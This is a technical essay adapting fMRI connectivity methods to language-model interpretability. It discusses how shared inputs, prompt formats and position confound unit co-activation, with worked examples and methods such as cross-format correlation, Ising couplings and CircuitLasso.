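Alertness also changes neural activity itself. According to *Challenges in the measurement and interpretation of dynamic functional connectivity*, a third of supposedly awake people in a resting scan with their eyes closed enter light sleep within three minutes. *Multimodal state-dependent connectivity analysis of arousal and autonomic centers in the brainstem and basal forebrain* reports that regions that regulate arousal correlate more strongly with the rest of the brain when people are drowsy. Regressing out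 the effects of breathing and heart rate reduced this difference but didn't eliminate it. Drowsiness may thus be a common input to many regions, and a correlation it causes can be entirely neural without reflecting any task-specific connection.

The evoked response also varies from trial to trial, and subtracting its average doesn't remove this variation. Suppose a picture evokes an average peak response of 2 in each of two regions that don't interact. The person's attention varies across trials, making both responses grow or shrink together with a standard deviation of 25%, or 0.5. After the average is subtracted, the peaks still share a variance of 0.5² = 0.25. If each region also has unrelated variance of 1, their background correlation at the peak is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2.

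Cole and colleagues see such variation as partly an advantage, because real interactions between regions also vary from trial to trial and so survive the subtraction. They are less sure about errors and learning. Mistakes often produce a strong response in several regions, which an FIR model won't remove if it includes only the planned events. Whether this response should be removed depends on whether the researcher considers it part of the coupling or a confound. Responses to the start and end of a block can also remain if the model includes only individual trials. Al-Aidroos and colleagues avoided this by giving all blocks of a condition the same timing and modelling each block as a whole.

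### The dispute over the global signal

*Global signal regression* is a simpler way to remove noise that affects the whole brain. The researcher averages the signal over the brain and regresses this average out of every region's signal. This can remove widespread effects of motion, breathing and blood flow without a separate measurement of each, but critics object that it distorts the remaining correlations. *Low Frequency Systemic Hemodynamic "Noise" in Resting State BOLD fMRI* warns that the method can create negative correlations between regions, and recommends methods that track the delay of the blood-flow signal instead.

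Regressing out the global signal can make unrelated regions correlate negatively. Suppose half the brain follows a signal a and the other half an unrelated signal b of equal variance. The global signal is (a + b)/2. Regressing it out leaves (a − b)/2 in the first half and (b − a)/2 in the second, so the two halves now correlate at −1. The effect is usually weaker in real brains because they have many networks, but the signals left after regression always sum to zero across the brain, so some regions must offset others. The global signal can also contain neural activity, such as the widespread changes that accompany drowsiness.

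Researchers who study background connectivity differ on whether to include the global signal among the nuisance signals. Li, Wang and colleagues left it out, as did Cole and colleagues, while Frank and Zeithamova (2023), in *Evaluating methods for measuring background connectivity*, included it.

### Two ways to remove the response

Frank and Zeithamova scanned 56 people at rest and while they watched faces, one every 12 seconds. They removed the responses to the faces in two ways, with an FIR model that had six time points two seconds apart and with a low-pass filter that removes all fluctuations faster than one cycle every 16 seconds. Because the faces appeared every 12 seconds, the filter removes the regular rise and fall they cause. The filter is quicker to compute than an FIR model, but it works only when trials are regularly spaced, and it also removes fast fluctuations unrelated to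 the faces.

The two methods gave very similar connectivity among 100 brain regions. Both preserved the brain's large-scale networks and each person's distinctive pattern of connections. The FIR results resembled the resting scan more closely. The strength of particular connections differed more between rest and task, so a person with an unusually strong connection at rest did not necessarily have the same strong connection while watching faces.

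Frank and Zeithamova used the resting scan as their standard, which suits researchers who want to get resting-state networks from task data. *Within-individual precision mapping of brain networks exclusively using task data* uses residuals in this way to map individual people's networks. Similarity to rest is a less suitable standard for studying how a task changes coupling, because a real task effect would make the task and resting scans less similar. Shared noise, such as the blood-flow signal, could also make the scans look alike.

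Another method, *beta-series correlation*, estimates the size of each region's response on every trial, then correlates these sizes between regions across trials. This is similar to recording one activation per prompt in a language model. Cole and colleagues expect the method to avoid most of the inflation they found, but they did not test it. Pooling trials from different conditions would bring back some of the inflation, because two regions that both respond more strongly to faces than to scenes would correlate for that reason alone.

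| Method | What it keeps | What it discards | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task connectivity | All shared variation | Nothing beyond the noise that the researcher regresses out | Evoked responses and leftover noise |
| Correlation between people or separate trials | Responses that recur with the stimulus | Intrinsic activity, and noise that does not recur | Separate responses to the same stimulus, and nuisances that recur |
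| PPI with a standard response shape | Differences in slope between conditions | The part of the average response that fits the assumed shape | The part of the response that does not fit |
| Background connectivity with an FIR model | Intrinsic activity and trial-to-trial variation | The average response at each time point | Motion, blood flow, drowsiness and responses that vary in strength together |
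| Background connectivity with a low-pass filter | Slow fluctuations | Everything faster than the cutoff | Slow blood-flow signals and gradual changes in response strength |
| Beta-series correlation | Differences in response size between trials | Most fluctuations within a trial | A wrong response shape, shared changes in alertness and pooled conditions |

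## How to build repeated trials for a language model

Both fMRI checks depend on the brain responding a little differently each time the same stimulus appears. Correlating separate presentations removes this variation, while background connectivity keeps it. A language model has almost no such variation, because its units have practically the same activations whenever it reads the same prompt. (A chatbot's replies vary because software picks each new token partly at random from the predictions the model makes after processing the prompt.) *Transformer Connectomics* lists this determinism among the differences between models and brains.

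### Why rerunning a prompt tests nothing

Two runs of the same prompt can differ only because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which a chip adds them slightly affects the total, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains. That order can change with the hardware or with the batch size (the number of prompts the software processes together).

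In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured the effect of batch size by running the same texts through three models in batches of 4, 8 and 16. With 32-bit numbers, at least 99.9% of the residual-stream vectors at the last prompt token of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B were bit-for-bit identical across batch sizes. With bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format, the vectors typically differed by 0.5% to 1.3% of their length, depending on the model. Batches of 4 and 16 differed no more than batches of 4 and 8, so each batch size seems to produce new random rounding noise with no consistent direction.

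Copying the fMRI check would mean correlating unit A's activation in one run with unit B's in another, over many prompts. Without rounding noise, B's activations are the same in both runs, so the result equals the ordinary correlation. Rounding noise with a standard deviation of 1% of each unit's variation between prompts would lower the result by only 0.01%. Two units that respond to the token "Answer" would therefore pass this test. Background connectivity fails in the opposite way, because a unit's average over identical runs equals its activation in each run, and subtracting that average leaves only rounding noise.

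Rounding matters more once the model starts generating text. Khatri found that, in bfloat16, changing the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1% of texts, and that by the twentieth token the two runs had different tokens for 25%. Once the tokens differ, the two runs process different text, which is one reason to measure activations on the prompt.

A useful repeat must keep the content of the prompt and change the features that aren't being studied. In a study of capitals, the content is the country, and the repeats are differently worded questions about its capital. The closest fMRI parallel is an experiment in which people either heard or read the same narrative.

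### Content, format and their combination

Write a(c, f) for the activation of unit A on a prompt about item c in format f. Like the vectors that Song and Zhong split by text and position, it is the sum of four terms:

a(c, f) = μ + α(c) + β(f) + γ(c, f)

Here μ is the average over all items and formats. The content term α(c) is the average for item c over all formats, minus μ. The format term β(f) is the average for format f over all items, minus μ. The interaction γ(c, f) is what remains after subtracting the other three terms.

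Suppose a unit has activation 6 when the prompt about France is a statement and 8 when it is a question, while the values for Kenya are 0 and 6. If these are the only items and formats, the mean μ is 5. The content term is 2 for France and −2 for Kenya, and the format term is −2 for statements and 2 for questions. For France as a statement, μ and the two terms add up to 5 + 2 − 2 = 5. The actual activation is 6, so the interaction is 1.

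The equation is always exact because γ is whatever the other terms leave over. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of decomposition on activations in Llama 3.1 8B. Their prompts describe an event between two months, such as January and March, and say that the same length of time separates a third month, such as May, from one the model has to name (here, July). They varied the three given months independently and split the last token's activation into a mean, a term for each month, a term for each pair of months, and a term for all three together.

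Removing the interaction between the first two months sharply reduced accuracy around layers 15 to 17, and removing the three-way interaction did so in later layers. The model can therefore use an interaction term in its computation, so treating γ as noise would be a mistake. But removing the interactions for the other two pairs of months hardly affected accuracy, even though those terms also had a clear geometric structure. An intervention is therefore needed to test whether the model uses the variation that the decomposition finds.

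Prompt format can account for much of the variation in a model's output. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) combined 12 templates with 500 questions from each dataset. It then calculated how much the template and the question each contributed to the scores that 11 models gave the next token. The template contributed more in every model except GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. This result is for outputs, and the balance may differ for internal units.

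Now write α′, β′ and γ′ for the corresponding terms of unit B. If every item appears in every format, the covariance of the two units over all the prompts is

cov(a, b) = cov(α, α′) + cov(β, β′) + cov(γ, γ′)

Mixed terms such as cov(α, β′) are zero because each item appears equally often in each format. A template that activates both units contributes to cov(β, β′), which can be large even if the units have nothing else in common.

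### Correlating across formats

The *cross-format correlation* is the correlation, across content items, between one unit's activation in one format and a second unit's activation in another. For example, a researcher might correlate A's activation on the statement with B's activation on the question across countries. They then swap the formats, repeat this for other pairs of formats, and average the results. This is the counterpart of inter-subject functional correlation, with formats in place of listeners.

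If A is always measured in format f and B in format g, then β(f) and β′(g) are the same for every country, so they add nothing to the covariance. The interactions γ(c, f) and γ′(c, g) belong to different formats. If the researcher draws the formats at random from a large family, and α is the average over that family, then the covariance between these interactions averages to zero over many pairs of formats. The covariances between the content and interaction terms also average to zero, which leaves only cov(α, α′).

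That holds on average, but not for every pair of formats. Two formats that both contain "capital city of" may produce similar interactions, which the comparison does not remove. This is less likely when the formats differ widely.

Two hypothetical pairs of units show what the method can distinguish. Let C, C₁ and C₂ be properties that vary between items, and let F be a property that varies between formats. All four are independent with variance 1, and the researcher randomly assigns a format to each item.

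In one pair, A = C₁ + 2F and B = C₂ + 2F, so the units respond to different content but to the same property of the format. Each unit has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, their covariance is 4, and their ordinary correlation is 4/5 = 0.8. If the researcher measures B in a separate, randomly chosen format, the two values of F are unrelated and the correlation falls to 0.

In the other pair, both units equal C + 2F, so their ordinary correlation is 1. Across formats, their covariance is 1 and their variances are still 5, so the correlation is 0.2, even though the units respond identically to content. The format no longer contributes to the covariance but still adds to the variances, as intrinsic activity and noise do in a comparison between two listeners.

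A researcher can correct for this by measuring each unit's *cross-format reliability*, the correlation between its activation in one format and its activation in another. In this example, the reliability is 1/5 = 0.2 for both units. Dividing the cross-format correlation between the two units by √(0.2 × 0.2) gives 0.2/0.2 = 1.

| Correlation between A and B | C₁ + 2F and C₂ + 2F | Both C + 2F |
|---|---|---|
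| All prompts together | 0.8 | 1 |
| Each random half of the prompts | 0.8 | 1 |
| Across formats | 0 | 0.2 |
| Across formats, divided by reliability | 0 | 1 |

Splitting the prompts into random halves would not have exposed the false relationship. Both halves would contain the same mix of formats, so the correlation would be about 0.8 in each and look like a successful replication. Liu and colleagues' search for their functional networks in another 100 samples similarly tested whether the networks recur in new texts, but not whether they persist when the format changes.

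### When reliability is too low

Dividing by reliability follows a general rule that *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses to compare models. When two measurements have independent errors, the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. But researchers have to estimate the reliabilities, which is hard when they are small. With 50 countries, the estimate of a true reliability of 0.2 could easily be 0.06 or 0.34. Dividing an observed correlation of 0.2 by these estimates gives 3.3, which is impossible for a correlation, or 0.59.

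*Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) measures the effects of attention heads on two halves of a corpus. It treats an effect with a reliability below 0.3 as unresolvable and uses the divided value only as a diagnostic. When reliability is that low, a small correlation is not evidence that two things are unrelated. By this standard, the units with a reliability of 0.2 would not support a conclusion either way.

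A better remedy is to use the same two formats for every item. The format terms are then constant and drop out of both the variances and the covariance, so the units that both equal C + 2F correlate at 1 without any division. Real units also have interactions, which stay in the variances, but averaging A over several formats and B over several others shrinks these interactions. For example, suppose two identical units have a content term and an interaction that each have variance 1, and the interactions are independent between formats. The units correlate at 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 with one format each and at 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8 with four each.

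### Choosing items and formats

The most important step is to present every item in every format. If each item appears in only one format, no calculation can separate the effects of content from those of format. This was the problem when each type of reasoning came from its own benchmark.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows how much crossing prompt type with format can change a result. Other researchers had trained classifiers on a model's activations to detect whether a prompt is a test or an ordinary request, but their tests looked like benchmark questions and their requests like casual chat. Devbunova trained a classifier this way on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and it labelled 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests when they were laid out like benchmark questions. Rewriting the requests in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the classifier was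 responding to layout, not style. A classifier trained on both kinds of prompt in both formats had an error rate of 7.2%.

The experiment also illustrates two difficulties with crossing. The ordinary requests were the same in both formats, but the casual tests came from a separate collection of dialogues, which the improved classifier could have learned to recognise. Rewriting the same items is safer, but it can add cues of its own. The rewriting model had inserted answers into some of Devbunova's prompts, and removing them raised the original classifier's error rate from 55–70% to 94–95%.

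A researcher also has to decide which formats count as repeats. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats prompt variants as interchangeable only if they share the same task, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method. By this rule, open-ended and multiple-choice versions of a question are not repeats. Opiełka and colleagues' findings support the distinction, since the most influential heads had very different outputs in the two formats. Using only open-ended formats makes a real circuit more likely to recur, but the conclusion then applies only to open-ended questions.

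Two formats are rarely enough. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines classifiers for the same test-or-request distinction and finds that changing only the contrasting prompts can reverse the sign of a published relationship with model size. Averaging over more prompts can correct this, but averaging over more test items can't, because different prompts rank the models differently. In a co-activation study, 50 countries and ten formats require only 500 prompts, and the ten formats provide 90 ordered pairs for the cross-format correlation.

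### Position, token roles and held-out formats

A researcher can separate content from position by putting unrelated text of varying length before the question. The researcher has to choose the length independently for each combination of country and format. If France always followed a long prefix and Kenya a short one, position would depend on the country, and two units that track position would correlate across formats.

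Adding a prefix changes a prompt's context as well as the positions of its tokens. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares several ways of altering a prompt and finds that added context or a wrapper changes the set of active SAE features more than small local edits do. Including prefixes of the same length but with different words would help show how much of the change comes from position.

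The alternative is to hold position constant. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps only prompts of equal token length with corresponding words in the same places, and Arora, Liu and colleagues chose names, nouns and dates that kept their prompts the same length. Position then can't create a correlation across prompts. However, the result holds for only one arrangement of tokens, and the researcher has to discard items that don't fit.

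When prompts differ in length, the tenth token of one need not play the same role as the tenth token of another. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) solve this in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* by labelling groups of tokens with their role. In prompts about how long an event lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" are both labelled as the subject, although they have different numbers of tokens. Language models can create and apply such labels, and circuits based on their labels reproduced the studied model's behaviour about as well as circuits based on human labels.

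Haklay and colleagues also measured the effect of ignoring position. They scored how important connections in GPT-2 small are for completing a sentence with the right name. When they let positive and negative scores at different positions cancel, 17.1% of the top 1% of connections changed, compared with 3.9% when they applied one method to different samples of the data.

For capitals, the roles could be the last token of the country's name, the word "capital" and the last token of the prompt. A researcher can measure the two units at different roles, for example by correlating A at the country's name in one format with B at the end of the prompt in another. This can detect links between positions that a correlation over tokens would miss. Always using the last token of the name also avoids bias from longer names, which have more chances of a high activation.

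Finally, some formats and items should be held out from the search for correlated units. Even if none of the 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small were related, about 20 would correlate above 0.4 over 50 countries by chance, for any one pair of formats. If a researcher picked those pairs and reported the same correlations, the result would be due to chance alone. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* guards against this in a study of subject–verb agreement, with 32,000 prompts built from ten templates. It uses separate templates and words for calibration, feature selection, validation, testing and confirmation. Similarly, a co-activation study can choose groups of units using some countries and formats, then compute their cross-format correlations on others.

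### What the same-format excess measures

Within a single format, the format term is constant, so the covariance of two units over items is on average cov(α, α′) + cov(γ, γ′). Subtracting the cross-format covariance leaves cov(γ, γ′), the *same-format excess*, which measures how much the two units share responses to particular combinations of content and format. The researcher must compute the same-format covariance one format at a time, because pooling the formats would add cov(β, β′).

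The excess is calculated similarly to background connectivity. The researcher subtracts each unit's average for the item and its average for the format, and the residual is γ.

The resemblance is mostly formal because the residuals come from different sources. Much of the brain's residual activity is spontaneous, so it can reveal coupling that the stimulus doesn't produce. In a model, the prompt determines γ completely, so rerunning the prompt gives the same value. A large excess can't distinguish between at least two explanations. Two heads might retrieve capitals together only in certain formats, or both might respond to the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice format when the letters have a different order in other formats.

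To get closer to spontaneous activity, a researcher could add random noise to the model and run the same prompt many times. Because the prompt is constant, any correlation between units would have to come from the noise. The meaning of the correlation depends on where the noise enters. Noise in the token embeddings, the vectors the model starts with, reaches both A and B, so it is a common input. Noise added only to A is more informative, because B can then vary only if A affects it. But adding noise to A is an intervention, much like an ablation, so the researcher is no longer only observing correlations.

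Rounding already adds a little noise, but the noise enters throughout the model, so a correlation between rounding errors can't show which unit affected which.

The amount of noise matters too. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) added noise to token embeddings not to measure coupling but to create the corrupted inputs that many circuit-finding methods need. They tried amplitudes from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small and found different circuits as the amplitude changed. The overlap between circuits varied most at around 0.2. Anyone who uses noise to measure coupling should therefore try several amplitudes.

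### Correlations that pass wrongly

A high cross-format correlation shows that two units both respond to something about the item that stays the same across formats, but this need not be the content the researcher has in mind. Two units that track the length or frequency of a country's name will pass the test, because these properties are part of α(c). Two units that respond to the country but play unrelated roles in the model will also pass.

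Features may also recur across trials because the prompts share specific words. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces the features behind classifiers for concepts such as toxicity, prompt by prompt. The features that best predict the classifier's output appear in these traces 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. The pattern is strongest for toxicity and sentiment, where a small set of features tied to particular words keeps recurring. In trials about capital cities, a researcher could add formats that describe the country instead of naming it, such as "the country whose largest city is Nairobi". Units that respond only to the word "Kenya" would no longer recur across all the formats, although the model would also have to work out which country is meant.

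### Circuits that fail wrongly

A real circuit can fail the test if the model uses it only in some formats. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) extracted a separate circuit from GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts about subject–verb agreement. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested 136 pairs of task variants across four tasks and three models, and reported that a circuit found on one variant often failed on the other.

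Which prompt changes affect a circuit also depends on the model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) examines the circuits for completing a sentence with the right name. In GPT-2 these circuits depend strongly on the order of the two people's roles, while in Pythia, another family of small models, they depend more on surface wording. Prompts that vary only in wording might therefore make a circuit look general in one model and prompt-specific in another.

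Other results suggest more stability. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) rewords prompts that ask a model to rate a text, and renames labels such as "Sentence:". At least 45% of the components overlapped in every comparison, although the connections between them changed more. Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.80 between circuits from paraphrased prompts, against 0.56 when they resampled the original prompts. The higher overlap for paraphrasing is surprising, but part of the gap may arise because they paraphrased prompts for only two of their three tasks, so the two averages cover different tasks.

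*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) looks directly for mechanisms shared by different styles of prompt. It identifies attention heads whose output, translated into words, seems to name the task. For example, on "The capital city of Japan is", some heads give words like "cities". Such heads are good candidates for a mechanism that works across prompt formats, although this prompt already contains the word "city".

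The disagreement may arise partly because Wu and colleagues compared connections, which seem to change more easily than the components they join. Co-activation concerns components, so it may be less sensitive to format than their results suggest. But even when a component belongs to the circuit in two formats, its activation can vary across countries differently in each.

Averaging correlations across formats can hide a circuit that is specific to some formats. Suppose two units respond identically to the country in five of ten formats, and in the other five are unrelated to the country and to each other. Of the 90 ordered pairs of different formats, 20 contain two formats from the first group. The cross-format correlation is 1 for those pairs and 0 for the others, so the average is 0.22. Researchers should examine the correlation for each pair of formats before averaging. If the formats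 fall into clear groups, the units may form a circuit for one group, which researchers can test on held-out formats of the same kind.

### Established methods and the proposed one

Researchers already compare features across reworded prompts, mostly one feature at a time. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) measures how often an SAE feature that is active on a text remains active on a paraphrase of it, and compares this with how often the feature is active on a paraphrase of a different text. The difference between the two rates shows whether the feature follows the text's meaning or is active on most texts. This comparison serves much the same purpose as cross-format reliability, but it does not measure whether two features vary together.

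The steps for building the prompts have also been useful on their own, in studies of classifiers, model outputs and circuits. Deng and colleagues came closer to testing co-active groups across formats. They found features with one template and steered the model with another, but they did not recompute the correlations. The proposal to correlate one unit in one format with a different unit in another is adapted from fMRI, and its error rates are unknown. According to Wu and colleagues, paraphrase checks of any kind are not yet standard in circuit research.

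A sensible first trial would use a behaviour whose circuit researchers have already mapped by intervention, such as the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. The trial could compare pairs of heads inside the circuit with pairs that respond only to the template, and count how often the cross-format correlation distinguishes them. It should also include pairs that respond to the same names but serve different functions, since the method cannot exclude them.

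## Removing other common causes and choosing a fair null

Two units that track the length of a country's name can pass a cross-format test, because a long name is long in every format. Rewording the prompts won't remove this correlation, but a researcher who knows each name's length can remove much of it statistically. The researcher also needs a *null*, an estimate of how strongly the units would correlate if they had nothing relevant in common. If the null ignores what the prompts share, almost any group of units will appear to have something relevant in common.

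### Partial correlation

A *partial correlation* is the correlation between two variables after regression has removed the effect of a third variable from both. For units A and B and a measured property Z, it is

r(A,B|Z) = [r(A,B) − r(A,Z) × r(B,Z)] / √[(1 − r(A,Z)²) × (1 − r(B,Z)²)]

The two invented pairs of units described earlier both correlate at 0.8. In the first pair, the correlation arises because both units respond to the same prompt property. Each unit correlates with the property at √0.8, or about 0.89, so the product in the numerator is also 0.8 and the partial correlation is 0. In the second pair, A drives B. If A responds to the property just as strongly and B responds only through A, the partial correlation is 0.51, because A also passes on variation unrelated to the property.

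The method depends on measuring the right property accurately. If the researcher can measure only a substitute that correlates with Z at 0.8, the partial correlation for the first pair is 0.59 instead of 0.

Controlling for the wrong variable can create a correlation. Suppose two features are unrelated, each with variance 1, and a later feature equals their sum plus unrelated noise of variance 1. The first two features have a correlation of 0, but controlling for the later feature makes it −0.5, because when the later feature is high and one input is low, the other input is probably high. Controlling for a unit that lies between A and B is also a mistake, because it removes real influence of A on B. The safest controls are properties of the prompt and units in layers before both A and B.

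A researcher can also control for all the other units at once, using the inverse of the covariance matrix, Ω. The partial correlation of units a and b given the rest is −Ω(a,b)/√[Ω(a,a) × Ω(b,b)]. The covariance matrix has no inverse when there are more units than samples, which is normal for SAE features, so researchers add a penalty that pushes weak links to zero.

### The Ising model

SAE features are inactive on most tokens and never negative, so they don't fit the normal distribution that this use of the inverse matrix assumes. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, therefore used the *Ising model*, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They reduced each feature to s = 1 if it is active and s = −1 if it is not, and gave each pattern of active features the probability

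p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

The first sum runs over all pairs of features and the second over all single features. The *field* hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active in general. The *coupling* Jᵢⱼ describes how features i and j depend on each other, holding every other feature fixed, and it is zero exactly when they are independent given the others. With a coupling of 0.5, the odds that i is active are e² (about 7.4) times higher when j is active than when it isn't, and with a coupling of −0.5 they are lower by the same factor.

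Bhalla and colleagues ignored the sign of the couplings when grouping features. This is useful when an SAE splits one concept among features that are rarely active together, such as one for each day of the week. Their strong negative couplings then put them in the same group.

They applied the method to an SAE with 32,768 features from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. It recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, which they already knew the model represented. It also found a new group, for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. (Researchers have fitted Ising models to attention heads as well.)

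There is weaker evidence that the couplings were better than simpler measures. Bhalla and colleagues took three features each for colours, days and temperature, and compared how clearly five measures separated the three sets. Pearson correlation failed. The Ising couplings did well, but so did the conditional probability that one feature is active when another is, which doesn't adjust for the remaining features. The test therefore doesn't show that removing indirect links helped. It also used only nine features, and each concept had its own prompt template, so the wording could have helped to separate the sets.

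All the features in this experiment came from the same layer, and the SAE computes them from the same vector, so a coupling between two of them can't mean that one activates the other. It may mean that they represent parts of the same concept, which is what Bhalla and colleagues were looking for. The SAE itself may cause some negative couplings, because it keeps only 64 features per token on average, and keeping one can exclude another.

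### A template missing from the model

Bhalla and colleagues note that an unmeasured variable such as topic can make two features correlate. The Ising model doesn't solve this problem, because it holds constant only the units the researcher includes.

For example, suppose half the prompts use a certain template. Units A and B are each active on 90% of the prompts with this template and 10% of the others, and are otherwise unrelated. Both are then active on 41% of all prompts, neither on 41%, and each alone on 9%. An Ising model of just these two units gives a coupling of

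J = ¼ ln[(0.41 × 0.41) / (0.09 × 0.09)] ≈ 0.76

This would be a strong "direct" link, even though neither unit affects the other. Adding a third unit that follows the template in the same way reduces the coupling only to 0.52, because that unit indicates the prompt's template imperfectly. Adding the template itself as a variable reduces the coupling to 0.

A researcher who wrote the prompts can easily add such variables, including the template, the prompt length and the letter of the right answer. This is much harder with ordinary web text, because nobody has listed everything the documents share.

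### Regression from one layer to the next

If the units come from different layers, the researcher can use the order of the layers as well. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* introduces a method called CircuitLasso, which predicts each feature from all the features in the layer before it. It chooses the weights Aᵢⱼ that minimise

Σ(zⱼ − ΣAᵢⱼzᵢ)² + λΣ|Aᵢⱼ|

Here zᵢ is the activation of an earlier feature and zⱼ that of a later one. The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalises large weights, which sets many of them to zero. An earlier feature keeps a nonzero weight only if it improves the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty, so the method discards many links that a pairwise correlation would include.

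The paper tests CircuitLasso on InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits. The competing methods, edge attribution patching (EAP) and a refined version of it, use gradients to estimate the effects of interventions. The table gives the average number of errors across 16 of these models. The last row gives the score of a method that always reports no connections, a score that follows from the sizes of the true circuits.

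| Method | Connections missed | False connections | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 2.23 | 0.85 | 3.08 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 1.65 | 0.54 | 2.19 |
| CircuitLasso | 1.90 | 0.44 | 2.34 |
| No connections reported | 3.31 | 0 | 3.31 |

CircuitLasso was nearly as accurate as the best competitor and about three times as fast. But the true circuits average only 3.3 connections, so all three methods did just moderately better than reporting no connections. In four of the 16 models, CircuitLasso found none of the true connections.

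The paper then applies the method to GPT-2 small, using 8,551 sentences that linguists had marked as grammatical or not. It starts with the last-layer features that best predict this label and traces their links backwards. The prediction was weak. The best classifier labelled 72.8% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 69.1% when a strong penalty shrank the weights to almost nothing.

Each layer has 32,768 features, nearly four times the number of sentences. Many different sets of weights can therefore fit the data equally well, and the penalty determines which set the method reports. If two earlier features carry the same information, the method may arbitrarily keep one and drop the other.

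In ablation tests on the grammar task, the resulting circuits performed about as well as those from an intervention-based method. The paper also removes individual connections, but by setting weights to zero in the regression, not in GPT-2. This shows which connections matter to the regression's predictions, but GPT-2 may not use the same ones.

The paper acknowledges that the measured features don't include every common cause, and treats whatever they omit as part of the prediction error. This is too optimistic, because an omitted cause can also increase the weight of any measured feature that correlates with it. Regression also doesn't solve the problem of one signal persisting across layers. One of the circuits contains a chain of features for words ending in "-self" from layer 8 to layer 12, which could just be information that the residual stream carries forward.

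### What averaging over tokens hides

CircuitLasso averages each feature's activation over all the tokens in a sentence. Like any average over tokens, this is biased by sentence length. The "-self" feature in layer 12 reaches almost the same peak, about 1.53, in "Kiss himself." and "This list includes my name on itself." But its average is 0.305 in the first sentence and 0.170 in the second, because the second has more tokens.

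Averaging also discards token order. The circuit includes a link that the paper treats as spurious, from a hunger and thirst feature in layer 11 to the "-self" feature in layer 12. One of the sentences is "He said that himself was hungry." In GPT-2, information can move only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a feature active on "hungry" can't affect a feature active on "himself". An analysis that kept token positions could have ruled out any influence in this sentence, but the averages record only that both features were active somewhere in it.

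A researcher could keep the token positions and still detect links between tokens by letting each feature depend only on features at the same token and earlier ones. This adds many candidate links, so it would probably require starting with fewer features.

### Using the model's weights

Neuroscientists usually have to infer how strongly two brain regions are connected, but the weights of an open language model are all available, so a researcher can calculate whether unit A writes anything into the residual stream that unit B reads. If A writes the vector (2, 1) and B reads in the direction (1, 3), the strength of the connection is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. If the result is 0, A has no direct effect on B along this path, even if the two are strongly correlated.

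Anthropic's circuit-tracing work (2025) used such *virtual weights* between the features of a *cross-layer transcoder*. The transcoder is a relative of the SAE that approximates the model's MLPs, and its features can write to several later layers. On their own, the virtual weights were often misleading. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections were to features with no apparent relation to games.

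The cause is *interference*. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their directions must overlap. In 768 dimensions, two random unit vectors typically have a virtual weight with a magnitude of about 0.04, but the largest of 10 million such weights would be about 0.19. A large weight has no effect if the two features are never active on the same input.

The Anthropic researchers therefore multiplied each virtual weight V by a measure of co-activation:

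adjusted weight = V × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of the earlier and later features, and E is the average over many tokens. The fraction is the earlier feature's average activation, weighted toward tokens where the later one is strongly active. A virtual weight of 3 between features that are never active together becomes 0. A weight of 0.5 becomes 2 if the earlier feature's activation is 4 whenever the later one is active. After this adjustment, many more of the game feature's strongest connections made sense.

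The adjustment reintroduces some of the problems of co-activation. The researchers found that many tiny virtual weights became large, so the ranking depended heavily on which features were active together. Two features that respond to the token "Answer" could get a high score from a small accidental overlap between their directions. The adjustment can also hide inhibition. If one feature reliably suppresses another, the two are never active together, so their adjusted weight is 0.

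These weights also cover only direct paths through the residual stream at one token position. They leave out information that attention moves between tokens, such as a country's name carried to the end of the prompt. The attention pattern changes with the prompt, so no fixed weight can describe these paths between tokens.

Restricting the analysis to a narrow task can also reduce interference. For two-digit addition, the Anthropic researchers kept only the 2,931 features that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 possible problems. Most connections between these features then made sense without any adjustment for co-activation. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 connected to features for sums ending in 5.

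### Similar inputs make networks look similar

Common input also causes problems when researchers compare whole networks. They often make a table for each network of how similarly it represents every pair of inputs, then measure how well the two tables agree. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* that this can give misleading results. They compared the first layers of image-recognition networks using CKA, a popular score that is 1 for a perfect match. Two networks that they had scrambled with random noise scored 0.99, while a trained network and a further-trained version of it scored only 0.95.

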